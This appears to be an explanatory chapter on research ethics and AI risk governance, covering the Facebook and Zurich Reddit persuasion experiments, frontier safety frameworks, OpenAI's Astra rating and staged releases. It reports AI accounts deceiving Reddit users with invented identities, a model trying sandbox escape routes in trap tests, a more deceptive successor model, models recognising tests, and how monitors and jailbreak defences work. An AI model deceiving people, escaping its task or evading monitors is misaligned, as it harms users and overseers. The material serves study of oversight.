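Users are the group most likely to count as human subjects, since an experimenter deliberately changes what they see, but an IRB may not review the experiment. In January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users for a week. Its software left out some posts containing positive words for one group of users and some containing negative words for another. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out of a given viewing, depending on the user. For control groups, the software left out posts at random.

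Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. Seeing fewer negative posts had the opposite effect. The researchers calculated that on a network of Facebook's size, these tiny changes could amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

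No IRB reviewed the experiment before it ran. Facebook was a private company with no duty to follow the Common Rule. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided that its board had no jurisdiction because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes and the Cornell researchers had worked only with the results. The paper cited users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent, but users could not have learned from that policy that the study existed or how to leave it.

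After a public outcry, the journal's editors published a statement of concern that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent, but they did not retract the paper. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that Facebook admitted it had gone about the study in the wrong way. In October 2014, the company promised that a panel of its own staff would review research on sensitive subjects more closely.

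### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The second case did go before an ethics committee. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written arguments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members. People there state an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three treatments. In the first, language models saw only the post. In the second, another model also read up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments and guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The third used a model trained on comments that had won deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 replies and chose one through a knockout tournament judged by a model.

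| Source of the comment | Share that won a delta |
|---|---|
| AI with a profile of the author | 18% |
| AI with the post alone | 17% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9% |
| Human users | 3% |

The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because they excluded posts that were later deleted. Losing more than half of the sample makes the comparison with human users less reliable. *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, adds that the study did not control for other bots and trolls on the forum.

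The AI accounts' false identities included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) found that the accounts adopted an identity of some kind in 43% of the 1,532 comments it studied. A researcher had checked every comment for harmful content before it was posted, so the team evidently did not consider these false identities harmful. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the team had also falsely told the profiling model that the users had given informed consent.

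The ethics committee of Zurich's arts and social sciences faculty had reviewed the plan in April 2024. It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, so complying with its rules would have ended the experiment as designed, but the committee's advice was not binding. Pursuit reports that the researchers later added the personal profiling without asking for approval of the change.

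The researchers told the forum's moderators in March 2025, and the moderators told the users in April. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The moderators asked the university to prevent publication. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university first replied that this would be disproportionate because the project had yielded important insights and the risks were minimal. The researchers then apologised and decided not to publish. The lead researcher received a formal warning, even though the university says that this person had left before the experiment began and that the researchers were responsible.

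The committee promised stricter review and consultation with online communities. Its guide for applicants, the University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (September 2025), requires researchers who collect data covertly to explain the deception immediately afterwards and get written consent to use the data. It has no rule about consulting online communities.

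### Whether either study could have had a waiver

The researchers in Zurich argued that telling people about the AI would have made the study impossible. They had a point, because paid volunteers who know they are being watched may not argue as they would at home. An American IRB could have weighed that argument against the five conditions for waiving informed consent and stopped the study if it failed any of them.

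| Condition | Facebook | Zurich |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Likely for most users, but nobody screened out those in distress | Doubtful, given the invented trauma |
| Impracticable without a waiver | Doubtful, since volunteers could have agreed to unspecified changes | Doubtful, since other designs were available |
| Identifiable information necessary | Software counted the words, and the researchers did not read the posts | Two of the three treatments needed no profile |
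| Rights and welfare unharmed | Users had no way to refuse | Users had joined a forum that banned such comments |
| Information afterwards | Users learned of it from the published paper | Users learned of it from the moderators |

Other researchers have hidden part of a persuasion study from participants who consented to take part. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants agreed to join an experiment but did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), participants learned afterwards who or what had tried to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested covert persuasion for longer, using a purpose-built chatbot and 3,160 participants. The chatbot's hidden arguments moved opinions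 on an economic policy by about 1 percentage point in eight weeks, compared with 21 points for a single open attempt. None of these designs reproduces a public forum, but together they weaken the claim that such research requires an unannounced experiment on strangers.

In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, said that the team should also have obtained the moderators' permission, much as researchers ask a school before studying its pupils. Hurst admitted that a reviewer might not have foreseen an AI posing as a trauma therapist. A committee could have addressed that risk by asking to see 50 trial comments first.

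A company can sort its experiments by what they try to change. A test that only moves a button needs no special consent. If a test aims to alter users' moods, beliefs or attachment to the product, the company should use adult volunteers who have agreed in advance that the company may mislead them about the test's purpose. The Common Rule sets the same condition for exempting brief, harmless experiments that involve deception. The company should also explain the test afterwards and let people withdraw their data.

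### Harms outside an IRB's task

If the Zurich team had recruited volunteers, an IRB would have considered whether the conversations might upset them and whether their answers might leak, but not whether a political party could use the published method to run thousands of fake accounts. Under section 46.111 of the Common Rule, published in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), IRBs "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as a study's effect on public policy.

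Most harms of foundation models, such as fraud, job losses, biased hiring decisions and help with weapons, come from people applying a model after the research is over. An IRB often does not review the research at all, because a team that trains a model on public text has no human subjects. If the same team pays 30 volunteers to try the model, the IRB will examine the risks to those 30 people but exclude risks to the millions who may use it later.

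Stanford's Ethics and Society Review tries to fill this gap. It grew out of an email that the philosopher Debra Satz sent about a rejected grant, according to Stanford's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*.

The exclusion is narrower than many researchers assume. It concerns the later use of knowledge and does not require IRBs to ignore bystanders whom the research itself may harm. *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, by SACHRP, the committee that advises the US health department on human research, recommends that IRBs identify and reduce risks to such people. On Reddit, they would include an abuse survivor who read the false testimony but did not reply.

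### The Menlo Report

Computer security researchers faced the same problem earlier. Someone studying a network of hijacked computers may never interact with the owners, yet a mistake could disable their machines. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security published the Menlo Report, which adapts the Belmont principles to research on information and communication technology. It keeps the three principles and changes how researchers apply them:

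- **Respect for persons** extends to people who are not the targets of the research but whom it affects through their computers or data.
- **Beneficence** means identifying everyone with a stake in the work, weighing the harms and benefits to each, and planning how to limit any damage.
- **Justice** covers who bears the burdens, so researchers should not choose a group merely because its data is easy to collect.
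- **Respect for law and public interest**, a fourth principle, requires researchers to check the relevant laws, be open about their methods and accept responsibility for the results.

The main change is that review would depend on whether the work could harm people rather than on whether they meet the definition of a human subject. Review would then cover all four groups around a foundation model. An annotator's distress would count regardless of whom the data is about.

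The fourth principle needs careful handling because platform rules serve different purposes. The Zurich team broke a forum's rules, but researchers who create fake profiles to test whether a housing website discriminates also break that site's rules. A platform's terms of service protect its business as well as its users, and a company could write them to prevent any independent study. Reviewers should give more weight to rules that a community made to protect its members, such as r/ChangeMyView's ban on undisclosed AI.

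The Menlo Report is guidance, and no agency enforces it the way the US government enforces the Common Rule. Its influence comes largely through computer security conferences. Some of them direct authors to it and can reject a paper on ethical grounds, but they review the paper only after the experiment is over.

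## Assessing a model's dangers and securing its training

Biologists estimate how dangerous an experiment is before they start it, and choose a laboratory to match. AI developers have borrowed this approach for their most capable models, and Anthropic loosely modelled the levels in its first safety policy on biosafety levels. Estimating the danger has been the hard part, because developers learn most of what a model can do only after training it.

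### Asilomar and the biosafety levels

About 150 people, most of them biologists, attended the 1975 meeting at Asilomar that led to the NIH's rules on gene splicing. Paul Berg and four colleagues published a summary of its conclusions a few months later. Researchers were to plan containment as part of the experiment and match it as closely as possible to the estimated risk.

Berg and colleagues sorted experiments into four risk classes, from minimal to high. Minimal-risk work needed little more than good laboratory habits, while high-risk work needed airlocks, showers and treatment of the exhaust air. They advised against a few experiments altogether, such as copying genes from highly dangerous pathogens, because no available containment was good enough.

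They also wanted a barrier that would hold even if someone broke the rules, so they proposed using microbes that could not survive outside the laboratory. By 1976 the microbiologist Roy Curtiss and his team had developed a strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that died without nutrients rarely found outside the lab. As work continued without the feared accidents, the NIH relaxed many of its early rules. The Asilomar scheme dealt only with accidents, because the organisers had deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda.

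Biologists now use two separate ratings. The risk group describes the agent, and the biosafety level describes the precautions for a particular piece of work.

| Biosafety level | Typical precautions | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open bench, lab coats, handwashing | Growing a harmless strain of *E. coli* |
| 2 | Restricted access, and a ventilated cabinet for anything that might create a spray | Growing *Salmonella* |
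| 3 | All open work in cabinets, two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows inwards | Growing tuberculosis bacteria |
| 4 | Air-supplied suits or sealed cabinets in an isolated zone | Growing the Ebola virus |

The two ratings often have the same number, but not always. Suppose a laboratory wants to work on tuberculosis. The assessment goes roughly as follows:

1. The researcher looks up the bacterium in the NIH's list and finds it in risk group 3, for agents that cause serious or fatal disease that doctors may be able to prevent or treat.
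2. The researcher adjusts for the strain. One that resists the usual drugs is more dangerous, while the weakened strain in the BCG vaccine is in group 2.
3. The researcher considers the procedures. Tuberculosis spreads through the air and a handful of bacteria can infect someone, so anything that creates a fine spray is hazardous. Staff can generally examine a patient's sample at level 2 if they avoid such procedures, but they need level 3 to grow the bacteria in quantity.
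4. The laboratory checks that its staff have the training and that its equipment works.
5. The biosafety committee reviews the assessment, and the researcher repeats it if the plan changes.

### The same steps for an AI model

A frontier developer follows a similar sequence when addressing, for example, the danger that a model could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a known biological weapon.

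1. The developer writes a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, how they would do it and what stops them now. In this case the obstacle may be practical skill, since textbooks already contain much of the theory.
2. It tests whether the model removes that obstacle. A quick test might consist of written questions about failed experiments. A slower one would give some novices the model and others only a search engine, then compare their work at the bench.
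3. It compares the results with a capability threshold that it has defined in advance.
4. If the model has reached the threshold, the developer adds safeguards. These might include classifiers (small models that detect and block dangerous exchanges), checks on who can use an unfiltered version, and better protection of the weights against theft.
5. It attacks its own safeguards, estimates the risk that remains and decides whether to accept it. This remainder is the residual risk.

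A poor result in the second step is weaker evidence than a good one, because a model that failed may only have needed better tools or a better prompt. Testers call drawing out a model's full ability "elicitation". Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some tests in the first year of its safety policy had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or picking the best of several answers. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models' abilities as a result. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared 12 companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that only seven dealt with elicitation.

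High scores can be ambiguous too. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low. But a model that passes a written test may still be of little use to a novice in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were unclear. Such trials also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

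Because of this uncertainty, several developers added safeguards in 2025 without waiting for proof of danger. The biologists at Asilomar were cautious for the same reason. But adding safeguards before there is proof makes a threshold less informative to outsiders, because a company that says it "cannot rule out" a dangerous ability may have strong evidence of danger or just poor tests.

### Three company frameworks

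The current version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework to cover training more fully.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known types and one for new types that could be at least as deadly as COVID-19. The third covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could sabotage important work. The fourth covers AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research.

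Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), published in April, uses Critical Capability Levels. These cover weapons, hacking, AI research and manipulation, which is a model's power to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. The new version also added "tracked" capability levels in some areas. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, as part of ordinary development.

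| Developer | Areas with thresholds | What happens at a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; hacking; AI self-improvement | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development too |
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | The company carries out its own planned measures and explains the remaining risk in a public report |
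| Google DeepMind | Weapons of mass destruction; hacking; manipulation; AI research and loss of control | A written safety case before general release, and stronger protection of the weights |

Because of these differences, the same model could need a written safety case at one company and no special treatment at another. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, so a model that OpenAI would have to treat as Critical might not trigger any specific requirement at Anthropic, although the company could still restrict it. Only Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation.

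The frameworks also vary in how precisely they specify when development would stop. In METR's comparison, eight of the 12 policies set out conditions for halting it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary, describes the latest version of the company's framework as an improvement but criticises it for still relying on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

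### From AI Safety Levels to Risk Reports

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in September 2023, was much closer to biosafety. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a fixed set of safeguards for models of a certain ability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. The policy specified levels 2 and 3 in detail but left the higher ones largely undefined.

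In the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, "ASL" (AI Safety Level) could refer to either a model or its safeguards. The second version, in October 2024, used capability thresholds for models and kept ASLs for safeguards, much as biologists separate risk groups from biosafety levels. In May 2025 Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards, which include classifiers for conversations about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it developed better classifiers because it had to meet this standard.

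Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, dropped fixed lists of safeguards for future models. Anthropic now publishes two sets of measures for each threshold. It plans to carry out the first set whatever its competitors do. The second set is what it thinks the whole industry would need to do to keep the risk low, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it if other companies don't. For new types of biological weapon, for example, the company plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use. Its recommendation for the industry is much more demanding and would probably require safeguards and security that can withstand well-funded, well-staffed attackers.

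Under the new policy, the Risk Report is the main record of a safety decision. It describes the threats, the evidence about each model's abilities and behaviour, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. It also covers some models that only Anthropic's staff use. If the company finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research than any it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

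Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how such an argument works. One part considers whether Anthropic's models might secretly work against the company. It breaks the case for low risk into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe hidden misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) is very unlikely, and that the company's monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe if some misalignment existed. It then lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes. Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed the assessment, and the report includes that review.

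A critic can challenge a particular claim in such an argument, whereas a checklist shows only whether a safeguard exists. But an argument lacks the clear pass mark of a checklist. Anthropic concedes in the policy that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

### Whether Anthropic broke its promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Version 3 contains no such unconditional commitment. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on and made it harder for companies and governments to trust one another's commitments. He gives the company credit for announcing the change openly.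 In a second post, he describes the new version as a plan that depends on trusting Anthropic, since the company can change it at any time.

Anthropic argues in its defence that the thresholds turned out to be too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act, that the US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and that the company could not have met the highest standards by itself. For the last claim, it cites the research institute RAND, which judged that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

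The company also argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. For this reason, earlier versions of its policy reserved the right to relax the safeguards if a competitor went ahead without them. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the rewrite at Anthropic, thinks the earlier strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake.

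These are decent reasons for preferring the new policy, but they don't fully answer the charge. Someone who took a job at Anthropic, or opposed a law because companies were already binding themselves, would have relied more on the main commitment than on the exception. By Anthropic's account, the situation it feared, in which it paused and others raced ahead, had not yet arisen. It withdrew the promise before keeping it required any great sacrifice. That was more honest than quietly breaking it later, but outsiders now have little reason to count on the next promise.

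Version 3.4 keeps some conditional commitments. Anthropic will delay development if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if necessary to match its competitors' safeguards, provided that all of them have strong ones. Neither condition is likely to hold often. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pointed out that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and the second commitment no longer applies if even one competitor lacks strong safeguards.

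Biosafety mostly avoids this problem because its rules also bind competing laboratories. A university cannot move its tuberculosis work to a level 2 room because a rival has done so. Amodei now wants similar rules for AI. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, his essay of 30 November 2026 called for a law "blocking the training or deployment" of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such a law would be close to the promise Anthropic dropped, but it would apply to everyone.

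### A threshold that depends on a forecast

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard it can be to tell whether a company has crossed a threshold. A model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost would meet it. A doubling in the pace of AI progress would also meet it, if AI's own contribution to research plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

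Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in an ordinary year developers use 3 times as much computing power and find methods that are 3 times as efficient. Together these are equivalent to a 9-fold increase in scale. At double the pace, one year would bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), because each year's gain multiplies the last. Doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling the pace, and might speed up progress by much less.

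In its August report, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models were low but found it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold by mid-July. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's wider investigation estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval extends well below and above 2, so even an evaluator with extensive access could not determine from this measure whether the acceleration was below a factor of 2.

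On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in a stock-market filing the next day that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The statements are compatible, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's direction. But some of the policy's duties apply only to a model that crosses the threshold, so it is unclear whether the filing triggers them.

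Using forecasts is reasonable because benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research behind it is over, but outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen. Zinner points out that the filing did not specify which models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

At this threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, and wants its own testers to become better at getting past its safeguards than the outsiders it rewards for doing so. These plans would make a dangerous acceleration easier to notice, but none would directly slow it.

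### OpenAI's Astra

OpenAI applied its most serious threshold for the first time in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents in a hacking test had compromised systems belonging to another company, Hugging Face. Astra, then an unreleased model, was not involved. OpenAI was already tightening its security when tests of Astra gave it a second reason to slow down.

A model reaches the Critical threshold for hacking if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold on 7 August, when it paused some of its internal work on the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer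 had previously slowed its own model because of concerns about hacking.

The threat model was that criminals or hostile states might use Astra to attack others, or that Astra might break into systems without anyone asking it to. The second danger also exists during training, because developers let a model run code and use tools long before they release it.

OpenAI's largest slowdown in training followed the Hugging Face incident rather than the finding about Astra. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company used the time to attack and strengthen its own research systems and extend its monitoring. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer while it used smaller runs to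 check the model's behaviour and the safeguards.

The company also isolated programs that run code written by a model, so that a single break-in would not give a model access to the internet or to other internal systems. Some research resumed quickly under these controls, but on 18 August engineers still had to move a significant number of tasks to the more secure systems.

Monitoring was the other main safeguard. OpenAI had previously concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which a model used tools. Under the new system, simple detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which read the model's reasoning and check what it did. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to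 stop the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. At that rate, a company with 10,000 chips running models in training and testing would need roughly another 2,000 to monitor them. That is expensive, but a level 3 laboratory also costs far more to build and run than an ordinary one, and biologists accept the expense as part of the work.

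OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and gives its evidence in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control of the operating system.

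This is strong evidence of extraordinary ability, but the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and the published expert tests covered only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI had to judge whether that was enough to meet the threshold, and chose the more cautious answer.

The evidence about safeguards is less conclusive. In a test of "jailbreaks", tricks for getting a model to ignore its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but attackers can keep trying. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915^20). Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why OpenAI also relies on classifiers, monitoring and restrictions on who may use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

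To test whether Astra would break out of its task, OpenAI gave it very hard or impossible hacking problems and deliberately left open a route into the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to use such routes in 56% of these tests when its usual safeguards were off. Astra never tried, which may mean that it was better aligned or that it detected the trap. Good behaviour in one model is also weak evidence about the next, since the successor whose launch OpenAI dropped that autumn was more deceptive than Astra.

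OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It did not publish a probability of failure or say how much risk it would have considered too high, so outsiders cannot tell how close the decision was. Once the new security requirements were in place, it had restarted the large training run on 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical rating. The framework allows training to continue under adequate safeguards.

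### Where the comparison with biology fails

A biologist who plans to work with the tuberculosis bacterium can look up its risk group before ordering any equipment. Nobody can draw up a list of risk groups for future AI models, because each model is new and its abilities emerge in training. By the time tests show that a model can break into well-protected computers, it has already been running on the developer's computers.

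Biology has some of the same difficulty, since nobody can look up the dangers of a virus that does not exist yet. Biologists therefore start at the containment level that the worst plausible result would require and relax it later if the evidence allows. AI developers know how capable the last model was and how much more computing power the next will use, so they could similarly secure the training systems, before training begins, for a model one threshold above the last.

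Anthropic came close to this in November 2026. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if necessary. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company was using the time to set up better-protected computing systems and move technical staff to safety work. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on its successors. That is long enough for many automated tests but far too short for anything like the laboratory trial in biology.

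A model's rating also goes out of date faster than a microbe's. Frozen bacteria change little in a year, but users can make an unchanged model more capable by giving it new tools or finding better prompts, so its developer has to repeat the tests. Unlike bacteria, a model may behave better because it is being tested, so the developer cannot take good results at face value.

The other large difference is who judges the risk. A biologist also drafts a risk assessment, but uses a risk group that others have assigned, and a committee checks the result. An AI developer writes the threat model, chooses the tests, sets the threshold and decides whether the model has passed. The developer can also change the threshold, whereas a laboratory cannot redefine risk group 3 halfway through an experiment. Anthropic revised its definition of automated research in April and again in July 2026, while its models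 were getting closer to meeting it. The company gave sensible reasons, including that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize".

Companies sometimes grade their own models strictly. OpenAI's rating of Astra delayed a valuable product, though it also showed customers how capable the product was. Outside reviewers now check some of these judgements, usually after the developer has made them. It would help if reviewers and developers also agreed on the tests and thresholds before training began, and if developers could not change either until the assessment was finished.

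## Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, a developer gives a model more users or more functions in steps, and decides between steps whether to continue. Tests before release show what a model can do, but they predict poorly what millions of people will do with it. A developer that starts with a few users can find problems while they are still small. It can also give others time to prepare, so that software companies, for example, can fix their products before hackers get a similar model. These two aims call for different first users, and the main releases of 2026 did more to give others time to prepare than to find problems.

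### What a developer can stage

A developer can expand a release by giving more people access, enabling more of the model's functions, publishing larger versions, or sharing more of its underlying components, including the weights. It can also combine these approaches, for instance by giving biologists functions that it blocks for everyone else.

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted the releases of 2018 to 2022 into six levels of access:

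| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | Imagen, Google's image generator |
| Gradual or staged | A series of larger or fuller releases | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A website or app that the developer runs | Midjourney, an image generator |
| Cloud or API | A connection through which other programs can use the model | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not everything behind them | Meta's OPT-175B |
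| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM |

Staged release differs from the other levels in this list because it is a way of moving between them. Solaiman's main point is that a more open system is easier for outsiders to study and audit but harder for its developer to control. An API is a compromise, because researchers can query the model while the developer watches for suspicious behaviour and limits how much each person can use it.

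Releasing a model in stages also requires keeping its weights secure. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days. Giving weights only to approved researchers is similarly unreliable, because any of them can pass the files on.

Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* bases its advice on the type of model and the type of release. The Partnership is a non-profit that brings together AI companies, academics and civil society groups. A developer first decides which of three descriptions fits its model: a specialised model with little potential for harm, such as a music generator; a general-purpose model, or a narrow one with dangerous uses, such as imitating voices; or a frontier model. The developer then chooses closed development, a research release,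 restricted access through a service, or open access. If two descriptions fit, the developer should choose the one for the more capable model. Developers should repeat the process after a major update, such as adding video to a text model.

For a specialised model with open weights, the advice on monitoring is little more than to read public feedback. The advice for frontier models is stricter. When Boucher, a blogger, asked the Partnership's online tool about opening up a frontier model, it recommended starting with staged rollouts and restricted access. Boucher interpreted this as advice not to open up the model.

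Stages have no standard length. Solaiman thought that serious research into a system's social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

### GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 was the first well-known staged release of a language model. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 but published only the smallest of four versions, because it feared people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or flood social media with abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the nine months that followed.

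| Month | Version published | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | The announcement of GPT-2 |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four versions, for training detectors |
| August | 774 million | A first report on social impacts |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector and an updated report |

Between stages, OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It also gave four research institutions early access so they could study misuse, bias and detection.

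Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing misuse, but few explicit plans and no working tools. They believed media attention had prompted most of the discussion, which had declined by May. They conceded that their monitoring could miss a skilled criminal group or a government.

The partners' results were more worrying. Researchers at Cornell University showed people hand-picked fake news stories written by GPT-2. Readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time, and those from the two largest versions about 75% of the time, similar to real *New York Times* articles. In a follow-up that used automatic filtering instead of hand-picking, stories from the largest version were only slightly more credible than those from the next largest. This was a decent reason to release the largest version, since it would add little to what a propagandist could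 already download.

Many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger to attract attention. They also complained that withholding the model hurt academics who couldn't afford to train their own. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that others could build one. A student in Munich reproduced GPT-2 but decided not to publish it after talking to other researchers. Zellers and colleagues, who built a fake-news generator called GROVER, argued that publishing such models helps defenders, because their largest GROVER model recognised text from GROVER models with 92% accuracy. OpenAI replied that attackers would benefit too, but it accepted that secrecy could no longer work once it had described GPT-2 and published the small versions.

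GPT-2 was probably too weak to do much damage, so its uneventful release is poor evidence that releasing a model in stages prevents harm. OpenAI gave each version to the whole public at once and could not recall it, so OpenAI could use what it learned only to decide about the next, larger version.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026, developers instead staged who could use a model and which functions were available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

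On 7 April Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It chose them because they could repair software that many others depend on. It also offered up to $100 million in free usage.

By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company selected organisations that met its security requirements and whose software, if attacked, could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic estimates that in most cases such an attack could affect more than 100 million people.

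Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and defenders benefit from a head start only if they install the patches before then. Anthropic said that checking and patching flaws had become the bottleneck. Finding another 10,000 flaws would not help much if the maintainers were still working through the first batch.

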